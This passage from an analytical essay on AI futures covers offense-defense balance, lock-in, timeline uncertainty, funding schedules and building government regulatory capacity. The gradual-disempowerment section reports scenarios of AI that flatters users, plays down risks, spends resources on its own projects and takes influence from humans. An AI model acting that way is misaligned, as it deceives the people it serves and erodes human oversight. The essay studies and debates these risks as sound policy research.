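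Holden Karnofsky used lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century in history, but later listed it among the argument's weakest points. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his main treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that the blog Overcoming Bias had criticised it.

Finnveden and colleagues' argument also concerns what would be possible, and someone would still have to want it. A democratic singleton could permanently remain the only power in the world while holding elections and rewriting its laws every year as its values changed.

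### Several powers that deter one another

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, challenged the idea that economic growth alone could bring domination. He pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea, yet the United States cannot dictate to either. A country that can answer any attack with nuclear weapons can do enormous damage to a much richer one. On this view, producing 72% of world output, or even 99%, would not give a country a decisive strategic advantage.

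Davidson accepted that he should have addressed this, but replied that such a large economic lead would bring a technological lead, which would probably at some point let the leader disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Another commenter suggested that a country with most of its industry in space would have less to fear from a nuclear attack. Both developments would take time, so Winter-Levy's objection seems right for the first years after research is automated, when a new way of destroying submarines still has to be built and tested. It is much less reassuring after decades of unequal growth.

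A balance of power that lasts beyond the transition, unlike mutual sabotage of AI projects, would need threats that still work when several states have superintelligence. Each state would have to be confident that it could retaliate after any attack its rivals' AI might devise, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

A lasting balance of power could be very expensive. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage, because small forces are enough to deter an attack. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then takes large forces and any war is large. A very strong offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller, quicker and cheaper. That prediction about the wars fits the seizure of a province better than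 an engineered pandemic, and it would be rash to rely on it for weapons that superintelligence might invent.

Deterrence is also a state risk, as it can fail in any year. If a pair of powers has a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophic war, the chance over a century is about 10%. Five powers form ten pairs, and the chance rises to about 63%. This treats the pairs as independent, whereas in practice a third country may restrain an aggressor or get drawn into its war. Still, even an equilibrium in which nobody wants to attack can end by accident.

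If AI let the powers make promises that none could later break, they could escape this risk by agreeing to set up a joint authority to enforce arms limits and divide the resources of space. That authority could itself be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. He argues that a singleton created by consent in advance might share its benefits more equally than one that a winner imposed.

### Widely spread power with strong defence

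Buterin hopes for a world in which good defences let many people and countries hold power without fearing one another. Whether such a world could last depends on how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides gain resources. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, find that in some kinds of conflict, more resources on both sides help the attacker at first and the defender later.

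Their clearest example is the search for unknown flaws in software. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, with neither number greater than *N*. If the two sides search independently, defenders will have missed a fraction (*N* − *D*)/*N* of what the attackers find. The expected number of flaws that attackers can use is therefore

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

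If software has 100 flaws and attackers and defenders each find 10, attackers can expect to have 9 that defenders missed. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, falls back to 9 if each finds 90, and reaches zero if both find them all. AI that greatly improves the search for flaws could therefore make software less safe for some years and much safer later.

The same pattern appears in a model of invasions. When both armies are small, an attacker can concentrate its troops where the defender has few, but if both grow large enough, the defender can hold the whole front. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of its cost, and in 1940 Germany went round it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have had a better chance if both countries had spent twice as much.

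The paper gives four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. A fully defended point must hold. Defenders with enough resources must be able to defend every point fully. When resources are lower, attackers must be able to find a gap somewhere. Finally, the attack as a whole must achieve something if even one point fails and almost nothing if all of them hold.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If each side fires 10 missiles and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target, two of the attacker's missiles get through on average. With 1,000 missiles on each side, about 200 get through. To stop them all, a defender would need a wall of interceptors, but the interceptors would get in one another's way. Drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so a large enough swarm might form such a wall, though Garfinkel and Dafoe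 consider this far from certain.

The model of software flaws assumes that defenders repair everything they find and that programmers add no new flaws. The first assumption looks doubtful, given the backlog of open-source repairs in 2026. If defenders repair only half of what they find and both sides find all 100 flaws, attackers can still use 50, compared with none in the original model. At any repair rate of half or less, extra searching by both sides always helps the attackers. The long-run advantage of defence therefore depends on people or AI making repairs much faster. Defenders would also benefit if both sides used similar AI tools, because the two sides would then tend to find the same flaws.

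Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technology shifts the balance much. *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* summarises his evidence that abilities to attack and defend have both grown enormously in computing and biology over the past century without attacks becoming relatively more common. Part of the debate concerns a graph of deaths in conflict, which shows no clear long-run trend. Cullen O'Keefe objects in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths do not measure the balance. For example, nuclear weapons make it far easier to destroy a city than to protect one, yet they have killed nobody in war since 1945 because governments fear retaliation.

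*A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* compares fears that the balance between offence and defence will be badly upset to predictions that the world would run out of oil. High oil prices led people to find more oil and use less of it, and damaging attacks likewise give people a reason to pay for defence. This describes computer crime well, because victims recover and buy better protection. It works less well if defences take ten years to build or if the first attack kills most of the people who would have paid for them.

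Strong defence would protect small powers from conquest but not from falling behind economically. Davidson imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the economy. Under accelerating growth, 51 of them could stop trading with the other 49 and outgrow them. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first 51. But Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold the 51 together, or a government could if they were all in one country. Power would stay widely spread only if new technology spread too, or if the stronger members accepted rules that guaranteed the others access to it.

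### Formal human control, with real influence passing to AI

People could also lose power without anyone taking it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that even gradual improvements in AI could permanently deprive humanity of influence. In its scenario, companies replace workers and then managers because AI is cheaper and better. AI comes to produce most of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. Governments that no longer depend on human workers have less reason to listen to them, and leave more decisions to AI. Elections and shareholder meetings might continue but have less and less effect.

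These changes reinforce one another. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies will tend to write laws that suit those companies, and AI-made media may persuade voters to accept those laws. A country that kept people in charge would risk falling behind countries that didn't. The arrangement could then last even if nearly everyone disliked it, since no country would want to be the first to reverse it.

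Davidson disputes much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies, chips and land, so the income would go to them. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. He therefore thinks a few people are more likely to end up with nearly all the power, which would be bad but different from everyone losing it. He guesses that everyone losing power while AI does what its developers intend is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

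He also asks how Trump, Xi and the heads of a few AI companies would lose control if they had honest AI to warn them. Only a few dozen people would have to agree to stop, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. AI that was only slightly misaligned might also not stay misaligned. Millions of copies would work on alignment for years, and if they made no real progress, something worse than slight misalignment would be wrong with them.

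*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* rejects the idea that humans could remain in charge as owners, living on the profits of an AI economy to which they contributed little. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the industrial revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who had once held absolute power became figureheads. Some aristocratic families are still very rich, though, so the example is better evidence that owners can lose political power than that they lose their property.

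The share of wealth that humans keep depends heavily on whether AI systems own any. Suppose AI systems control 5% of all wealth for their own purposes and it grows 25% a year, while human wealth grows 20% because people spend part of their income. AI would control half of all wealth after about 72 years. A small tax on AI wealth could close the gap in growth rates. If AI owned nothing, the human share would remain 100% at any growth rate. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues therefore depends on wealth, or decisions about it, passing to AI.

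Davidson tries to state the argument in its strongest form by describing a scenario in which around twenty leading companies and several blocs of countries compete, and customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the risks. People come to think it is fine for AI to spend some resources on its own projects. Those who object use AI less, so they grow poorer relative to everyone else. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected.

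Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like Kulveit's include only the feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs or their say in government may form movements, strike or vote for bans, possibly before the AI they fear arrives, though Jedlička warns that this reaction could itself bring violent conflict. The objection is strongest for the early stages, because strikes might achieve nothing once governments no longer need people's work.

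*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of meaningful influence as an existential catastrophe only if people have also permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. A government that lets AI run its tax system does not meet that test if it can still switch to another system. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, questioned whether the outcome would be bad from an impartial point of view. Most people do not regret the aristocracy's decline, but the people who replaced the aristocrats could plainly enjoy their lives, and nobody knows whether AI systems could.

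### How far do the date and speed decide the outcome?

The date and speed of the transition affect how many actors lead, how large the gaps between them are and how widely defences have spread. No model derives the final balance of power from these conditions, so the table is a judgement about which outcomes each condition makes more likely.

| Transition | Leading actors | Gaps between them | Defences | Arrangement favoured |
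|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and fast | A few American companies | Large | Patchy | One dominant power |
| Early and slow | The United States and China | Small | Patchy at first | Mutual deterrence |
| Late and slow | Several countries, many companies | Small | Widespread | Spread power, or influence passing to AI |
| Late and fast | Whoever finds the missing idea | Possibly very large | Widespread, but built for older threats | One dominant power, unless the defences hold |

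The capability gap between leader and follower probably depends more on how fast AI improves than on when advanced AI arrives. With a seven-month lag like China's, the leader would be about 1.5 times as capable as the follower if capability doubled every year, and 128 times as capable if it doubled every month. Faster progress would also give the follower's spies and engineers far less time to copy anything before it was out of date.

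The date matters more for defences and for the number of actors. By 2045 many countries could have finished even the slower defences, and more of them might make their own chips. That would favour widely spread power, but competition among many actors also drives Davidson's strongest version of gradual disempowerment. It would be easier for two or three leading powers to agree on limits, though any one of them would be closer to dominating the others.

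Political choices could still override these tendencies. The leader in a fast takeoff might honour an earlier promise to share its gains, and a coup could produce a dictatorship after a slow takeoff. One arrangement could also turn into another. A dominant power might gradually hand its decisions to AI until its human rulers were figureheads, and states that had deterred one another for decades might agree to a common authority. Such changes would be harder after an early, fast transition if the winner can lock in its position, and the values it preserved would be those of a small group that had only months to choose them.

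## How should effort be divided when the date is unknown?

People who expect advanced AI in 2027 would spend their money and time differently from people who expect it in 2045. The first group would fix known security flaws and write plans for the companies that lead today. The second could train students, build up AI safety research in China or start negotiating a treaty. Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, so anyone who wants to help has to decide how much weight to give each date.

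### Planning for the whole range of dates

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that informed people disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single year. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 gave the next presidential term a higher probability than any other, but a plan for that term alone would have ignored a 65% chance of some other date. *Enough about AI timelines* describes people who treat the median date as a deadline, abandon a project that would do the most good around 2029, and spend months looking for a faster one that turns out to be worse. This is a mistake because half the probability lies after the median, and a project can do some good before its peak.

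Ord thinks two other errors are common in government. One is to hear that credible dates run from next year to the next century and choose the most convenient one. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the experts to agree. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are very close, when only blunt emergency measures will be left.

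Ord recommends hedging against early arrival, which means putting more effort into preparing for early dates than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little of this. Specialists in AI safety already do a lot of it, perhaps too much, and he worries that they neglect work that takes five years or more to produce results.

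Ord's main example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the risk of being too late removes only a fifth of the book's expected value. Slow projects can also grow. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Both that organisation and Ord's earlier book *The Precipice* had time to succeed, but they were chosen as examples after they had succeeded, and they began when transformative AI was further away.

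The discount on slow work depends heavily on the forecast. According to the blog Multiplier, Greenblatt gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031. If full automation ended a book's influence, one begun in March 2026 would lose about half its value. If the chance of full automation within five years were 80%, the book would lose four-fifths of its value and would need to be five times as good as a quick alternative to be worth writing. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time after they allow for AI. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it can remain the best even after a large discount.

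Planning for late dates also means planning for a different world. Ord points out that by 2035 today's leading AI companies may have collapsed, unemployment could be in double figures, and the public may demand rules that no legislature would pass now. He is therefore less keen on plans tailored to current leaders and technology. He would also like people who warn about AI to avoid statements that would discredit them if it came late. But that caution could be harmful if AI comes early, because a warning hedged to allow for arrival in 2045 may not persuade anyone to act in 2027.

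### Why favour early dates?

Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if a given timeline turns out to be true. A timeline with a 10% chance deserves as much attention as one with a 50% chance if its leverage is five times as high.

People usually argue for prioritising early dates because fewer people will have time to prepare for them. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2028, almost everyone who can prepare for it is already working on it. If that takes until 2045, governments and thousands of new researchers will probably have joined them, so one more person will make less difference. Early dates are also easier to plan for. Multiplier cites Greenblatt's argument that people can already name the companies, countries and political leaders likely to matter in the next few years, and know roughly which techniques developers will use. Anyone preparing for 2045 has to guess these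 things.

Work that prepares for advanced AI to arrive early is often still useful if it arrives late. A team that learns to audit the models of 2027 will have years of experience by 2035, even if its methods need replacing. Preparation for a late arrival is less often useful if AI arrives early. For example, a student who will finish training in 2034 cannot help in 2028. It therefore seems sensible to prepare for an early arrival first, and for a later one if advanced AI has not yet arrived.

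That order fails for work whose steps must follow one another over many years, because a larger budget later cannot make up for a late start. At 15% growth a year, a field started in 2027 would be about three times as large by 2045 as one started in 2035. Forethought gives other examples, such as supporting candidates for junior political offices, who may need a decade to reach influential ones.

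Slow research may still be useful if AI comes early, because automated researchers could continue it. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* adds that if people had no unfinished agendas to hand over, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

### Does the best date depend on what one can offer?

Forethought replies that the case for early dates leaves out the value of the future that people make more likely when they reduce the risk of AI takeover. The good they do is the size of the reduction multiplied by that value. Taylor and MacAskill estimate that this future would be roughly 30 to 50% more valuable if AI research were automated in 2035 instead of 2027. If a researcher could reduce the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, they would have to reduce it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do more good there.

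Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this test, but that funders probably don't. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend usefully in a year or two because there are too few trained people to hire. With more time, funders can pay for new organisations and, if takeoff is slow, for huge numbers of AI workers, which don't have to be recruited one by one. Forethought therefore suggests that funders concerned about takeover plan for dates closer to 2035.

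Other work aims to improve the future if AI does not take over, for example by preventing coups. Its value is the size of the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. Forethought expects that chance to be higher at later dates. If it were 60% in 2027 and 80% in 2045, the same improvement would be worth a third more in 2045. Forethought tentatively recommends that people doing this work plan for dates around 2045. It is unsure whether they could achieve as much then, because people worried about AI have unusually close ties to today's leading companies and might have little influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

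These comparisons deliberately leave out how likely each date is. If 2027 were twice as likely as 2035, the researcher would need to reduce the risk in the early scenario by only about 0.65 to 0.75 points for that scenario to be the better target. If 2027 were twice as likely as 2045, the extra third would not make 2045 the better target for work on the quality of the future. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts therefore has good reason to favour early dates for most kinds of work, while someone who agrees with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel can follow Forethought's division much more closely.

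### A worked example with a master's degree

*Timelines to what? A proposal*, a post on Multiplier, combines likelihood and leverage in one calculation. In its example, someone is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033 and only earlier work counted, the two options would be equally good, because five years of work at 1.4 times the effect equal seven ordinary years.

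The post then replaces the arrival date with "decision importance", the share of the most important decisions about AI that people will make in each period. People will make some of these decisions before AI reaches a given milestone and others years afterwards, when they choose how to use it. Greenblatt endorsed rough figures of 15% before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036, and 40% later.

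On these figures, taking the degree is slightly better. Someone who skips it works at normal effectiveness through periods that contain 60% of the importance up to 2036. Someone who takes it misses the first 15% but is 1.4 times as effective during the other 45%, which is equivalent to 63% at normal effectiveness.

The last step is to multiply each share by the leverage of work in that period. The post uses 3 before 2029, 1 for the two middle periods and one third after 2036. The results are 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, or about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13% of the 103.3 total. With this weighting, the degree is clearly worse, because missing the early period loses 45 units instead of 15, and the comparison becomes 63 against 90.

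The table repeats the calculation with other multipliers. Its last column shows how the degree would change the person's total impact up to 2036.

| Multipliers for the four periods | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | After 2036 | Effect of the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1/3 | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% | −30% |
| 1.5, 1, 1, 2/3 | 24% | 27% | 21% | 28% | −7% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% | +5% |
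| 1, 1, 1, 3 | 8% | 14% | 11% | 67% | +5% |

The early period's share ranges from 8% to 44%, even though every row uses the same assumptions about when people will make the decisions. Most of the original result therefore comes from the multipliers, which make work before 2029 nine times as valuable as work after 2036 when the decisions are equally important. The multipliers are adapted from the median answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 survey at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and the post says they may be "totally wrong". Someone who works on the quality of the future and accepts Forethought's reasons for planning for 2045 might prefer a split closer to the last row.

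The degree makes no difference after 2036, so the decision to take it depends only on the early multiplier. The degree is worthwhile if that multiplier is below 1.2. The arguments about neglect and clear targets are therefore enough to decide against the degree if they support a multiplier above 1.2, even if they don't support one as high as three.

A funder could also use these shares to divide a budget, provided that each doubling of spending on a period does about as much good as the last. Spending in proportion to the shares then makes the final dollar do equal good in every period, so a budget of $100 million would be split into $44 million, $24 million, $19 million and $13 million. But the shares apply to everyone's combined spending. Suppose others already spend $900 million, of which $540 million is for dates before 2029. The new funder's $100 million would bring the total to $1 billion,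 of which $440 million should go to those dates, so the funder should spend nothing on them. Ord suspects AI safety specialists may already lean this far towards early dates, while Multiplier suggests their present balance may be about right. Ord admits it is hard to know the full range of work under way.

### Should people do the work now or build up resources first?

Ord considered a similar question in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help, so direct research may address the wrong problem. He called this nearsightedness, and thought it could make research done in 2014 less than a tenth as valuable as research done later.

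Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. Correcting a movement's course sooner prevents more wasted effort, and a skill learned early is useful for longer. An hour spent recruiting people might eventually produce a hundred hours of work. Research may also have to proceed in stages, each depending on the one before, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered. He concluded that effort in the next decade should go mainly to growth, skills and strategy, with more direct research in the decades after that.

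Ord relied on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, a decade of preparation from 2014 would have left only about three years for direct research. Nearsightedness was still a real problem, because the language models that now dominate AI did not exist in 2014. Readers who discussed the essay more than a decade later disagreed about whether the field should have put more into growth. An early commenter pointed out that a movement needs interesting research to attract people, so growth and research are hard to separate.

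Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, showed that uncertainty about the date can reverse Ord's advice. The paper compares AI that arrives within 20 years (S) with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away (L). People have little idea how hard the safety problem is, so Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work done. An extra unit of work then adds an amount proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the work that people will have done by the time they need a solution. If *p* is the probability of each case and *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, work on the early case is more valuable than work on the late one by a factor of

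*p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S)

When researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated each ratio, their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. They thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely as late AI, but by their estimates an extra unit of work on early AI was still worth about three times as much, because so few people would have time to contribute.

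A second model assumes that work attracts more work. If the field grows exponentially, making it 1% larger today keeps it 1% larger until AI arrives, whatever the date. Extra work is then more valuable on whichever problem has received less so far, because enlarging that problem's field by 1% takes less work. The researchers' median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much work as the early one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on the late case is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early case. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two models.

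Many people would now say that the early period is at least as likely as the late one. If the two were equally likely, the first model would give 15 and the second 3, so both would favour preparing for early AI. The other inputs are still uncertain. Using the lowest estimate for every ratio in the first model gives 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt warns that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion.

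### How fast should funders spend?

A funder who saves money earns interest, but may still be holding it after the important decisions have been made. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice for a single funder. The funder can spend on research or on influence over AI developers, and each extra dollar spent in the same year achieves less than the one before. As people become better prepared, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when little risk is left.

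The table shows roughly what share of its capital the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Median date of AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5 to 6.5% |

A harder problem is a reason for funders to spend faster if they expect AI soon, but more slowly if they expect it late. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. A small effort barely improves the odds of solving a hard problem. A funder with decades to wait therefore does better to let its money grow until it can pay for a large effort, but one that expects AI in 2030 doesn't have time to do this.

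Cook and Corlouer thought funders were spending 3% or less in 2022, and every figure in the table is higher than that. With a median date of 2030 and a problem of medium difficulty, the best plan raised the chance of success by 39% in relative terms compared with spending 4% a year. With a median of 2050 and a hard problem, the relative increase was less than 2%.

Their model has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them. It also leaves out research that other people fund, and assumes that spending cannot change the date of AGI. More than half of the $32 billion they counted as the effective altruism movement's money was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the month after publication. The risk of losing savings is another reason to spend early.

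In the model, if funders learned the date of AGI six months ahead and could spend 10% of their money in that time, the chance of success would be 36% higher than with no warning. If they had a year's warning and could spend 20%, it would be 56% higher. Surprisingly, the prospect of a warning also makes it better to spend more before it comes.

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the model to estimate the value of a better forecast by comparing a median date of 2027 with one of 2039. A funder who was almost certain of the wrong date would raise the chance of success by 20 to 40% by switching to the right plan, but moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the early date made very little difference. This supports Ord's advice to plan for a wide range of dates, since a funder who already does so gains little from refining the forecast.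 It also makes overconfidence the main error to avoid. Funders lost more by wrongly expecting the later date when the problem was of medium difficulty, and more by wrongly expecting the earlier date when it was hard.

### Option value and triggers

People can also prepare in ways that let them decide later, when they know more. The value of keeping that choice is called option value. Suppose strict rules on AI would bring a benefit of 100 if a dangerous system is coming and a loss of 60 if it isn't, and the chance of danger is 30%. Imposing the rules now gives an average loss of 12 (0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60). A government that instead spends 5 on inspectors, and imposes the rules only if they find the danger, gains 25 on average. Even if the inspectors miss half of the dangerous cases, it gains 10. But if the inspectors need four years of training and the danger arrives in two, the government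 loses the 5 it spent on them.

A commitment triggered by evidence settles the response in advance. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that helps novices make biological weapons until its safeguards pass an agreed test. People can support this promise whether they expect such a model in 2027 or 2045, because it places little burden on the company until the model exists.

A trigger has to come early enough for the response to work. A developer can pause on the day it sees a worrying test result, but defences that take years to build need an earlier trigger, such as a forecast.

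Triggers also go out of date. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the governor vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) uses this case to argue that legislators should let a regulator define which models count, because a regulator can update the definition much faster than a legislature can pass a new law. Someone independent also needs to judge whether events have met a trigger, as the disagreement over Anthropic's threshold showed.

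### Building government capacity before it is needed

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, apply option value to governments. They assume that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody knows what benefits or dangers it will bring. They expect its military uses to make some government oversight inevitable. Recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and writing suitable laws takes years, so a government that waits for certainty will start too late. They therefore want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend "an almost unlimited amount" on being able to regulate well.

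Much of what Winter and Bullock propose would place little burden on AI companies. One abandoned federal rule would have required about five companies to email the government a report on their most advanced systems every few months. Better whistleblower protection would let employees report a serious danger even if no law has been broken. This matters because it would probably have been legal to release a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview without warning. Governments would also hire more technical staff, test models themselves and keep a reserve of private experts for emergencies. The UK's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, CAISI, but Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little.

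They would also keep American states free to regulate AI until the federal government has its own rules. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so if it banned state rules without replacing them, the country might have neither state nor federal rules for years. Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* draws on their essay to recommend policies that would do good on as many timelines as possible.

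Some proposals suit an early date better than others. Congress could pass a reporting requirement or a whistleblower law within months if it wanted to, and a reserve of experts could start with a short list of names. Hiring a large permanent staff and building up independent auditors would probably take several years, so they would help more in 2035 than in 2027. Winter and Bullock argue that a measure with only a 5% chance of helping would be worth its cost because so much is at stake. That may justify the spending, but it does not help a government choose between two measures that need the same few engineers.

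Some people fear that a government with more power to regulate will use it too soon or abuse it. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list for this reason, and they would require governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. In a shorter version of the argument published in July, Bullock (2026) concedes some chance of abuse. One reader replied that a Supreme Court ruling in June had ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which would make it harder to build an expert regulator that lasts from one president to the next.

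People who want strict limits now object that waiting is risky. The option to act later is valuable only if a government can still use it when the evidence arrives, and a legislature might not hold even one vote during a four-month takeoff. Bullock accepts that building capacity will seem insufficient to them, but thinks they should still prefer it to the present situation. Another reader thought that deciding when to use the new powers would be the hardest problem. Legislators could settle part of this in advance by writing the trigger and the response into the law that sets up the agency.
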